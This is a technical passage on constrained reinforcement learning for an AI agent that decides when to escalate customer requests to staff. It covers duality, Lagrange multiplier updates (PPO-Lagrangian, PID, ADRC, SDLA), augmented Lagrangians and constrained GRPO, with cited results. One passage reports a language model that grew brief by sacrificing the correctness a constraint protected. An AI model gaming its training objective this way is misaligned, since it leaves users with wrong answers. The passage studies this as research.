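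$$\sum_{a}x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. The equation says that the agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. A computer solves for $x$, and the policy then takes each action in proportion to its frequency in that state.

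The method requires the value of every transition probability and uses a variable for every state-action pair. This is practical for three types of request, but not when the state is the text of a customer's message. Larger problems need the learning methods described in the next two sections.

### Why the best policy randomises

If the agent sees only a request's type, it cannot pick out 7 particular unusual requests, but it can escalate each unusual request with a probability of 35%, which gives 7 on average. A policy that always takes the same action on requests of the same type has to escalate all 20 unusual ones to meet the limit, so it escalates 30 requests in total instead of 17. If the state also includes a running count, the agent can escalate the first 7 unusual requests of the day, with no randomness. A customer may find either the random rule or the counting rule arbitrary, since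 both can treat two identical requests differently.

Charusaie and Samadi show that randomising also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise, under a budget for the expert's time, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. As in packing a knapsack, each type of case takes up a different share of the budget, and the policy must give the expert all of a type or none of it. With randomising, the problem becomes a linear programme. For a single limit, the best policy again gives the expert the cases where help most improves the chance of a right answer, and it randomises among those exactly on the threshold. In the shop example, the improvement is 0.40 for risky requests, 0.10 for unusual ones and 0.01 for routine ones, and the threshold is 0.10.

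If the shop instead limits escalations to 17, the fewest errors it can achieve is 2, with the same policy. But if 10 of the routine requests became risky, keeping errors at 2 would take 26 escalations, while keeping escalations at 17 would raise errors to 3.8. The choice of limit therefore determines whether riskier work leads to more escalations for staff or more errors for customers.

### The multiplier as a price

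Kushwaha and colleagues also describe the other standard method, which turns the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* for one cost is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value that any policy achieves. It is never below the best reward of the constrained problem, because a feasible policy has $J_C(\pi)\le d$ and so loses nothing from the second term. The *dual problem* is to find the $\lambda$ that makes $g(\lambda)$ as small as possible.

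In the shop's problem the reward is $-1$ per escalation, so the constrained optimum is $-17$. With $\lambda=9$, the best policy escalates only risky requests, and $g(9)=-10-9\times0.7=-16.3$. With $\lambda=11$, it escalates the unusual ones too, and $g(11)=-30+11\times1.3=-15.7$. The minimum of $g$ is $g(10)=-17$, which equals the constrained optimum. This equality is called *strong duality*, and it means that minimizing $g$ over $\lambda$ gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly.

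Strong duality means that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian dual, which replaces each limit with a weighted penalty. It often fails when the objective is not concave, and expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality still holds for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses the table of how often a policy takes each action in each state. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy has exactly those frequencies, so its reward and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and some choice of penalty weights reaches each point on its graph.

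The shop's problem meets Slater's condition because escalating everything leads to no errors, which is below the limit of 2. It would not meet the condition if staff got 5% of requests wrong, because the fewest possible errors would then be 2.2. The agent would make 0.7 of those errors on routine requests, and staff would make the other 1.5 on the remaining 30 requests.

Duality can also fail when the policies or the model are restricted. If a shop rules out randomising and lets the agent see only the type of each request, it needs 30 escalations, but the dual problem still gives 17. Paternain and colleagues show that using a neural network causes only a small duality gap if the network can closely approximate any policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case with a gap, in which the transition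 probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to allow for the worst of them. There is no gap in this case if the transition probabilities are known.

At the optimum, the multiplier is the limit's shadow price, which here is 10 escalations per error, or 50 minutes of staff time. Cutting the limit from 2 errors to 1 would therefore raise escalations from 17 to 27. The shadow price matches the price the shop chose in the previous section, where an agent that was 90% sure of its decision was exactly at the threshold. The multiplier falls to 2.5 escalations per error for limits between 2.7 and 6.7, and to zero above 6.7, where the limit has no effect. Below 0.7, the agent has to start escalating routine requests, and the multiplier jumps to 100.

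In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to handle faults they had introduced into a test system for booking train tickets. The policy could carry out one of 12 repairs, escalate to an engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing. A successful repair earned a reward of 1 and an escalation earned 0. A failed repair brought a penalty and also counted as one unit of cost. The limit applied to the rate of failed repairs.

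| Limit on failed repairs | Escalated | Repairs that failed | Faults resolved, by policy or engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.2% | 7.8% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 16.2% | 76.8% |

If both rates are shares of all decisions, avoiding one failed repair took about 3.5 extra escalations across this range. The policy exceeded the two tighter limits. Dai and colleagues describe the limit as a hard requirement, but in their analysis the failure rate can exceed it by the errors in the policy's estimates. They also assume that the training records cover the situations that will arise in use.

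### A limit or a fixed penalty

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against replacing a non-negotiable limit with a penalty chosen before training. If a limit amounts to a penalty, the shop could do this and avoid constrained training. But because a penalty only sets a trade-off between reward and harm, the designer finds out the resulting level of harm only after training, and may have to train again with another penalty. In one of their examples, which required half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, a systematic search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs.

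In another example, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. They then tried a method that adjusts the multiplier during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and it reached the target with 15 of them. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search could have found a penalty that worked. Both examples are small supervised tasks, in which training is steadier than in reinforcement learning.

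Their argument about accountability does not depend on such tests. A regulator or manager can check a stated limit of 2 errors, and raising it to 3 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. A large penalty also doesn't rule out the harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere.

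Even the right fixed penalty may not lead an agent to meet a limit on errors with the fewest escalations. The main objection to using a limit is that the two approaches are equivalent once the right penalty is known. Paternain and colleagues' theorem supports this objection, since varying the penalties gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the limits. In the shop's example, however, a fixed penalty of 9 escalations per error leads to 2.7 errors, which is over the limit, and a penalty of 11 leads to 30 escalations, 13 more than necessary. At exactly 10, counting each error as 10 escalations, the total is 37 however many of the unusual requests the agent escalates, so training gives it no reason to escalate the 7 that are needed.

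*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. If the bonus for being in a region is too small, the agent spends half its time at the midpoint. If one region's bonus is large enough, the agent stays there permanently. At the one pair of bonuses in between, every policy earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the best policy, which chooses at random between the two available moves, from the others. The paper proposes adjusting the bonuses continually while the agent works, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average.

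Ties of this kind occur only when a group of cases has the same ratio of benefit to cost. If every request had a slightly different risk, each limit would have its own penalty, and training with that penalty would give the right policy. The designer would still have to find the penalty, and it would go out of date. Suppose the shop keeps its penalty at 10 and the agent improves, getting 9% of unusual requests wrong instead of 10%. The agent then stops escalating them, and expected errors rise to 2.5, which is over the limit.

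Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is the better choice for something the designer merely prefers to have less of. A penalty is also better when the designer knows how much staff time preventing an error is worth. If an error really loses the shop 50 minutes, a limit of 0.5 errors a day would be a mistake. The agent would have to escalate 50 requests, including 20 routine ones, and preventing the last 0.2 of an error would take 100 minutes of staff time to save the shop only 10. A designer who sets a limit can therefore miss that it takes an unreasonable amount of staff time to meet, just as one who sets a penalty can miss that it allows an unacceptable level of harm. The shop can check for an unreasonable limit by looking at the multiplier after training.

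### Averages, tails and every single day

The limit of 2 errors applies to the average day. If errors are independent, the policy that escalates 17 requests makes more than 2 errors on about 32% of days, and more than 4 on about 5%. Another policy could have the same averages by escalating 30 requests on a randomly chosen 35% of days and only the 10 risky ones on the rest. It would make more than 4 errors on about 8% of days. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) found larger differences between strategies for maintenance and medical treatment. All the strategies in one set had an average cost within the budget, but several had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it.

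A limit on the average can also allow a rare disaster. Suppose the agent can issue refunds in bulk, and on one day in 1,000 it wrongly refunds 2,000 customers. If it makes no other errors, it averages exactly 2 errors a day and meets the limit. Other kinds of limit give different results for this agent. Let $C$ be the number of errors in one day.

| Limit | Requirement | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
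| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 2$ | 2, so it passes |
| Chance constraint | $C>2$ on at most 1% of days | 0.1% of days, so it passes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of $C$ over the worst 1% of days at most 2 | 200, so it fails |
| Almost sure | $C\le 2$ every day | 2,000 on one day in 1,000, so it fails |

A chance constraint restricts how often the agent exceeds the limit but not by how much, so it suits harms that are equally bad once they pass a certain point. CVaR also reflects how large the harms are. Both are harder to train for than an average. The average total is the sum of the averages at each step, which is why the linear programme works, but the chance of exceeding a total can't be found by adding up the steps in this way. Suppose each of two decisions has a 50% chance of causing an error. The average is one error however the decisions are related, but the chance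 of two errors is 50% if they always fail together and zero if they never do. Kim and Jang therefore estimate the whole distribution of cost for each strategy in a short list, and choose the best one whose risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable. An ordinary CMDP can still handle a chance constraint on failure if a failure ends the episode, because giving failure a cost of 1 makes the average cost equal to the probability of failure.

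If the limit must hold on every single day, the state has to include the remaining budget. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), each action reduces the budget by its cost, and the agent can choose only actions whose cost is within the remaining budget. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites work in which the same addition to the state keeps the agent within a safety budget with probability one.

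This is simple for escalations, because the agent knows how much of the limit each one uses. With a strict limit of 20 a day, the software removes the option after the twentieth. The agent must then handle any later risky request alone, so during training it should learn to save some escalations. Errors are much harder to budget for, because the agent cannot tell in advance which decisions will be wrong. If the shop learned of each error immediately, the agent could act until it had made two and then escalate everything. If the shop learns of errors only weeks later, the agent can guarantee at most two only by acting on two requests and escalating the other 98.

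A less demanding approach limits the risk of each action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that limit from the remaining budget, the remaining number of steps and the context. Dai and colleagues limit the average failure rate during training, then check each repair afterwards. The check rejects a repair if its reach, its irreversibility or the uncertainty about its outcome is above a threshold, even if the average failure rate is well within the limit. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but a failed restart affects far more of the system and is harder to undo.

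Some requirements should not depend on any estimate of risk. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that can stay silent, ask, make a suggestion or act, and treats the user's permission as a limit on which actions are available. The software records what the user has authorised, and only a verified grant or withdrawal of consent changes that record. The agent may infer that the user would agree because they accepted similar suggestions in the past, but that inference does not count as permission.

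### Putting one goal strictly first

A *lexicographic* objective ranks policies by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, so it needs neither a penalty nor a numerical limit. *Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that can stop observing and wait for a fixed time, for instance while soup cooks in a simulated kitchen. Performing the task came first, and making as few decisions as possible came second. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each goal. At every step, it finds the actions whose estimated task reward is within a small tolerance $\sigma$ of the best, then picks the one expected to lead to the fewest decisions.

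In some environments, the agents waited for more than half of the task without performing worse. Their results were almost the same as those of agents trained on a weighted sum of the two goals, but Watson and colleagues did not have to search for the right weight in each environment. They note that algorithms of this kind are less mature than those for a single reward. The tasks also favored the method because they have many moments when waiting does no harm.

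Such ties are rare in escalation. If avoiding harm comes first, the shop's agent will escalate all 100 requests, because even a routine one has a 1% chance of error. If saving staff time comes first, it will never escalate. The tolerance therefore determines which requests the agent escalates. With $\sigma=0.01$ it handles routine requests itself, and with $\sigma=0.1$ it handles unusual ones too. The agent acts whenever the chance of error is at most $\sigma$, which is the single-decision rule with $\sigma$ in place of the ratio of costs.

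A lexicographic order is more useful when combined with a limit. The shop's first goal can be to keep any excess over 2 errors as small as possible, and its second to escalate as few requests as possible. When the limit is achievable, this gives the same policy as the constrained problem. If the limit is not achievable, for example because staff get 5% of requests wrong, the constrained problem has no solution. The ordered version still has one, in which the agent escalates the 30 unusual and risky requests and keeps the average at 2.2 errors.

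## Adjusting the price of a violation during training

The shop could work out that an error is worth 10 escalations only because it knew the error rate for each type of request. A designer who doesn't know these rates can let training set this weight, called the multiplier. The usual method, PPO-Lagrangian, starts the multiplier at zero or a guess. After every round of training, it raises the multiplier if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it if the policy stayed below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the method's popularity to Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, two sets of simulated robot tasks on which researchers compare methods. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses PPO-Lagrangian to train the choice between the AI's answer and a person's.

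### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The constrained version adds a second set of estimates, for cost, and one line that changes the multiplier:

```
start with a policy, a multiplier λ = 0 and a limit d
repeat:
    run the policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs
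    C   ← average total cost per episode
    A_R ← reward advantage of each action taken
    A_C ← cost advantage of each action taken
    A   ← (A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)
    update the policy with PPO, using A as the advantage
    λ   ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))
```

Suppose the shop's agent escalates half of the unusual requests and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong if it doesn't escalate. Escalating a request uses 0.5 more escalations than the policy's average per request, so the reward advantage is −0.5. It also lowers the expected number of errors by 0.05, so the cost advantage is −0.05. With a multiplier of 8, the weighted difference is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so training makes escalating less likely. With a multiplier of 12, it is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so training makes escalating more likely.

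Dividing the training objective by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which actions it favours. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use the division because a large multiplier would otherwise cause large, destabilising changes to the policy. They also train separate networks to predict reward and cost, because a single network that predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times cost would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed.

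PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its probability at the start of the round. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the policy gains nothing more from a good action once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. Some versions clip the reward and cost terms separately.

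The last line of the loop changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation. If the agent averages 2.7 errors against a limit of 2 and the step size $\eta$ is 1, the multiplier rises by 0.7.

### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reaches the right value only after the policy has exceeded the limit for some time. Suppose each round trains the shop's policy until it is optimal for the current multiplier, with $\eta=1$. In the first round the agent never escalates and makes 6.7 errors a day, which raises the multiplier from 0 to 4.7. The agent then escalates only the risky requests and makes 2.7 errors a day. The multiplier now rises by 0.7 per round and takes eight more rounds to pass 10, so the first nine policies all exceed the limit.

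A multiplier that starts at zero reaches 10 only after violations that add up to $10/\eta$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, that is 100 errors above the limit. These errors affect no customers if training uses past conversations, but an agent that learns on live requests would make them while serving real customers.

Once the multiplier passes 10, the agent escalates all unusual requests as well, and errors fall to 0.7. The multiplier then drops by 1.3, to 9.0, and the agent again stops escalating unusual requests. The policy keeps switching between 2.7 and 0.7 errors without settling at 2.

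Training the policy more gradually does not remove the problem. Let $q$ be the share of unusual requests that the agent escalates, on top of all the risky ones, so that it makes $2.7-2q$ errors. Raising $q$ improves the Lagrangian at a rate of $2(\lambda-10)$. If training changes $q$ in proportion to that rate, with speed $\kappa$, then

$$\dot q=2\kappa(\lambda-10),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta(0.7-2q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot q=-4\kappa\eta\,(q-0.35)$$

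where a dot means the rate of change over training. A weight on a spring without friction follows the same equation. The share $q$ swings around the correct 35% and never settles there, because the multiplier is furthest from 10 at the moment when $q$ passes 35%.

Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in Safety Gym, where the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which curvature in the reward and the cost damps the oscillation. In the shop's problem, each extra escalation costs the same and prevents the same number of errors, so there is no curvature and the oscillation never dies out.

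Some proofs that the method converges require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy can then violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect. In their tests, making the multiplier change faster by raising its step size eventually removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the robots earned less reward.

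### Responding to the current violation

Engineers who design thermostats and other controllers call a correction based on the total of past errors *integral control*. Stooke and colleagues add the two other parts of a standard *PID* controller, a proportional term and a derivative term:

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\right)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the cost in round $k$ minus the limit, and $I_k$ is the running total of these differences, which never goes below zero. $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three weights, called gains. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary update.

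The proportional term responds to the current violation. If the integral part of the shop's multiplier is 10 and $K_P=2$, the multiplier is 11.4 when the agent makes 2.7 errors and 9 when it makes 1.5, so the pressure to escalate eases as soon as errors fall below the limit. In the spring equation, this adds a friction term, $-4\kappa K_P\,\dot q$, which makes the swings die out. The proportional term can't replace the integral, because it is zero when errors are exactly at the limit, where the multiplier still has to be 10.

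The derivative term increases the price of a violation while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. It has no effect when the cost is falling, so it doesn't slow a return to safety.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym robots that range from a simple moving point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards, which often lie on the way to the goals. With the ordinary update, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term reduced the total violation during training in all four environments where they varied the gains, for nearly every integral gain they tried. In a harder task for the four-legged robot, the proportional term also achieved combinations of high reward and few violations that the ordinary update never reached. In another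 task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The gains still depend on the units. If the shop counts staff time in minutes instead of escalations, the right multiplier rises from 10 to 50, and all the gains need to be five times as large. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's part of each policy update to match the size of the reward's part. Training then went almost the same way when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

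Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after substantial tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier. However, 1% of episodes had costs above 83 with PID, compared with 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The paper's own method adds a temporary amount to the multiplier while the policy is over the limit. Like a proportional term, this amount grows with the violation, but it is smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, for two running tasks and two navigation tasks.

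| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper (running) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton (navigation) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |

PID earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier in the two running tasks but lost most of the reward in the two navigation tasks. Its controller gains may have suited running better, but a designer with a new problem, such as escalation, would not know in advance which gains to use.

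### Moving the target and penalising early

Two methods from 2026 are designed to prevent violations with less tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an engineering technique called *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC) to change the multiplier's update in two ways.

First, the update compares the cost with a target that moves smoothly from the starting cost to the limit. If the shop's agent starts at a steady 6.7 errors, the target after $t$ rounds is

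$$r(t)=2+4.7\,(1+ct)\,e^{-ct}.$$

With $c=0.1$, the target is 5.5 errors after 10 rounds, 2.9 after 30 and 2.2 after 50. The running total therefore doesn't build up a large excess before the agent has had a chance to learn.

Second, an *observer* estimates how much of the change in cost comes from factors other than the multiplier, such as noise or the policy learning to earn more reward. The update then corrects for that part. The full rule is close to a PID controller that follows the moving target, and the observer's gain helps set all three weights. The software estimates the smallest safe value of that gain from how abruptly the cost has been changing.

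Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training each method spent above the limit. The figures below are for two simulated driving tasks, each run with two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's episodes. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
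| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |

With two algorithms that also reuse older data, the improvement on RacecarGoal was only a few percentage points, and violations stayed near 70%. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the PPO version one at a time. On RacecarGoal, violations rose from 33% to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without the observer's gain. The method still needs tuning, since changing one of its other gains from 0.01 to 1 raised violations from 20% to 70%.

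Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running total altogether. In each round, their method (SDLA) calculates a new multiplier from the latest batch of episodes. The ordinary Lagrangian can't provide one in this way. For a fixed policy with average cost $\bar C$, the multiplier that minimises $\lambda(d-\bar C)$ is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as possible if it is above. SDLA instead minimises

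$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\right]+\lambda(d-\bar C)+\frac{\lambda^{2}}{2\beta}$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and cost of an episode, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are settings. Unless the multiplier is at zero or its upper bound, the solution is

$$\lambda=\beta\,(\bar C+m-d)$$

where $m$ is another average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. The multiplier therefore changes smoothly, and it becomes positive before the policy reaches the limit. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty begins at half the limit.

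Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, SDLA cut the share of training updates above the limit from 39% to 7% in one simulated running task and from 42% to 13% in another. The final reward in the first task was almost the same. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much from one update to the next, so a steadier multiplier can't explain the improvement. A version that responds only to the weighted average $m$, and starts the penalty when $m$ passes half the limit, still exceeded the limit in 25% of updates in the first task. This suggests that responding to the plain average cost $\bar C$ as well helps.

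On HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks, SDLA was the only method tested that met the cost limit in all 18 settings. One result raises doubts about the comparison. In the easiest version of the Armament Burden task, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5, while ordinary PPO with no cost limit earned 9.7. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so some of that gap must come from how well each agent learned the task. Yu and colleagues ran SDLA themselves but took the other results from archived runs.

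SDLA also needs a suitable $\beta$. With the default of 0.1 and the shop's units, an agent that never escalates would have a multiplier of at most 0.1 × (6.7 + 6.7 − 2) = 1.14. Escalating even a risky request is worthwhile only when the multiplier is above 2.5, so the agent would keep making 6.7 errors. A multiplier of 10 at 2 errors requires a $\beta$ of about 5. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if $\beta$ has the right value, but calculating that value requires knowing the right multiplier. In their tests, $\beta$ mattered less, and the final cost stayed below the limit for every $\beta$ they tried.

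### Which policy to deploy

If the multiplier oscillates, the policies can meet the limit on average over training even though no single policy meets it exactly. In the version of the shop's example where each round trains the policy fully, the multiplier rises by $0.7\eta$ after a round in which it is below 10 and falls by $1.3\eta$ after a round in which it is above 10. These changes balance if the multiplier is below 10 in 65% of rounds and above 10 in 35%. Policies from the rounds below 10 make 2.7 errors and those from the rounds above 10 make 0.7, so the average over all rounds is 0.65 × 2.7 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 2 errors.

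Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that many of the theoretical guarantees apply only to this kind of average. To get these guarantees, the shop would have to save every policy from training and draw one at random each morning. It would average 2 errors a day, but on most days the expected number would be 2.7. In practice, developers usually deploy the last policy, which has no such guarantee. Depending on when training stopped, the shop would either exceed its limit every day or escalate 30 requests instead of 17. It could test the saved policies and keep one that meets the limit, but in this example that would mean 13 extra escalations.

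A guarantee for the last policy is called *last-iterate convergence*. Lu and colleagues obtain one with an *augmented Lagrangian*, an older technique that adds a squared penalty for violations. Its effect is to make the price depend on the policy's own cost:

$$\text{price}=\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right)$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the squared penalty. Suppose that $\lambda=9.6$ and $\beta=4$. If the agent escalates no unusual requests, it makes 2.7 errors and the price is 12.4, so it should escalate more. If it escalates all of them, it makes 0.7 errors and the price is 4.4, so it should escalate fewer. The two pressures balance when the agent escalates 30% of them, because it then makes 2.1 errors and the price is exactly 10.

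The squared penalty thus breaks the tie that a fixed multiplier leaves between policies, and the single best policy now randomises. The multiplier then rises by half of $\beta$ times the remaining violation, to 9.8. The next policy makes 2.05 errors, and the one after that makes 2.025. The final policy is as close to the limit as the shop wants, and the shop can discard the earlier ones.

Lu and colleagues prove that the multiplier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ updates to bring both the reward and the cost within $\varepsilon$ of their targets. Including the policy training between those updates, the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ gradient calculations, so halving the error can take 64 times as much computing. The proof covers policies stored as a table and policies that score each action with a weighted sum of features, but not neural networks.

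In a small grid problem with a cliff, an ordinary method kept oscillating while the augmented Lagrangian converged smoothly, and two earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees also converged. On the larger Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which used neural network policies, the augmented Lagrangian did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update directly. The practical benefit so far is a more predictable final policy in small problems.

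### Multipliers in the training of language models

Developers often train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which doesn't use the networks that predict future reward and cost. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits and multipliers to this method. Each cost is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 if not, so a limit is the highest allowed rate of violations. For the shop's agent, one cost could mark attempts that end in an escalation and another those that end in a wrong decision.

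The designer has to choose when to divide by the standard deviation. One option is to combine reward and cost first, as $S=\lambda_R R-\lambda_C C$, and then normalise $S$. The other is to normalise each part separately and then combine them:

$$A=\lambda_R\,\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\lambda_C\,\frac{C-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

where a bar marks the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$ always add up to 1.

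Suppose the reward is a score with a standard deviation of 4, and one attempt in a group of 16 breaks a rule, which gives the cost a standard deviation of 0.24. With equal weights of 0.5, the cost has only about 6% of the influence on the update if the two are combined before normalising, compared with half if each is normalised first. Girgis and colleagues also show that when the parts are combined first, changing one multiplier changes the standard deviation that divides all of them. The multiplier for one rule can therefore affect how strongly training responds to the reward and to the other rules.

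Normalising first also has a drawback, because it changes the trade-off that the multipliers set. Combining first keeps the trade-off within each group in the original units and only rescales the result. Normalising first makes a violation count for more when it is rare within its group. In a group of 16 attempts, a single violation gets a standardised cost of 3.9, but if there are eight violations, each gets a cost of 1. As a result, the designer can no longer read the multiplier as a number of escalations per error. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly, but defend it by its results.

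They first compared the two options in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Combining first pushed violations almost to zero early on and kept them there. Normalising first let violations rise towards the limit, and gave more consistent training between runs. In an escalation problem, an agent that stayed far below its limit on errors would ask for help more often than necessary.

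The second test trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path, with a target of 99% compliance with each of three rules. The hardest rule was staying on the drivable area, which the model did in 79% of ordinary scenes before this training. Combining first raised that to 89% and normalising first to 93%, both short of the target. The car made less progress along its route with normalising first. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89% on the same rule but was better at avoiding collisions, and had the highest overall score on a harder set of artificial scenes.

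In the third test, language models solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while correctness and two formatting rules were constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers for models of three sizes, given in billions of parameters.

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
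| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The problem was clearest in the largest model. Its answers averaged 120 tokens when training combined the parts first, compared with 257 when training normalised them first, and many more were wrong. The model had become brief by sacrificing the correctness that the constraint was meant to protect. PPO-Lagrangian avoided this at the largest size, where it was about as accurate as the GRPO version that normalises first, but it has to train extra networks to predict reward and cost.

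## Restricting each update and each action

The multiplier methods in the previous section raise the penalty for violations only after measuring one during training. Other methods restrict the policy more directly. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and related methods accept a policy update only if the new policy's predicted cost is within the limit. Shields and action masks block individual actions.

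### How CPO chooses an update

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not just the last one. The algorithm therefore needs to know what a new policy will cost before using it. CPO predicts this from episodes of the current policy $\pi_k$, and chooses the new policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

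$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d\quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

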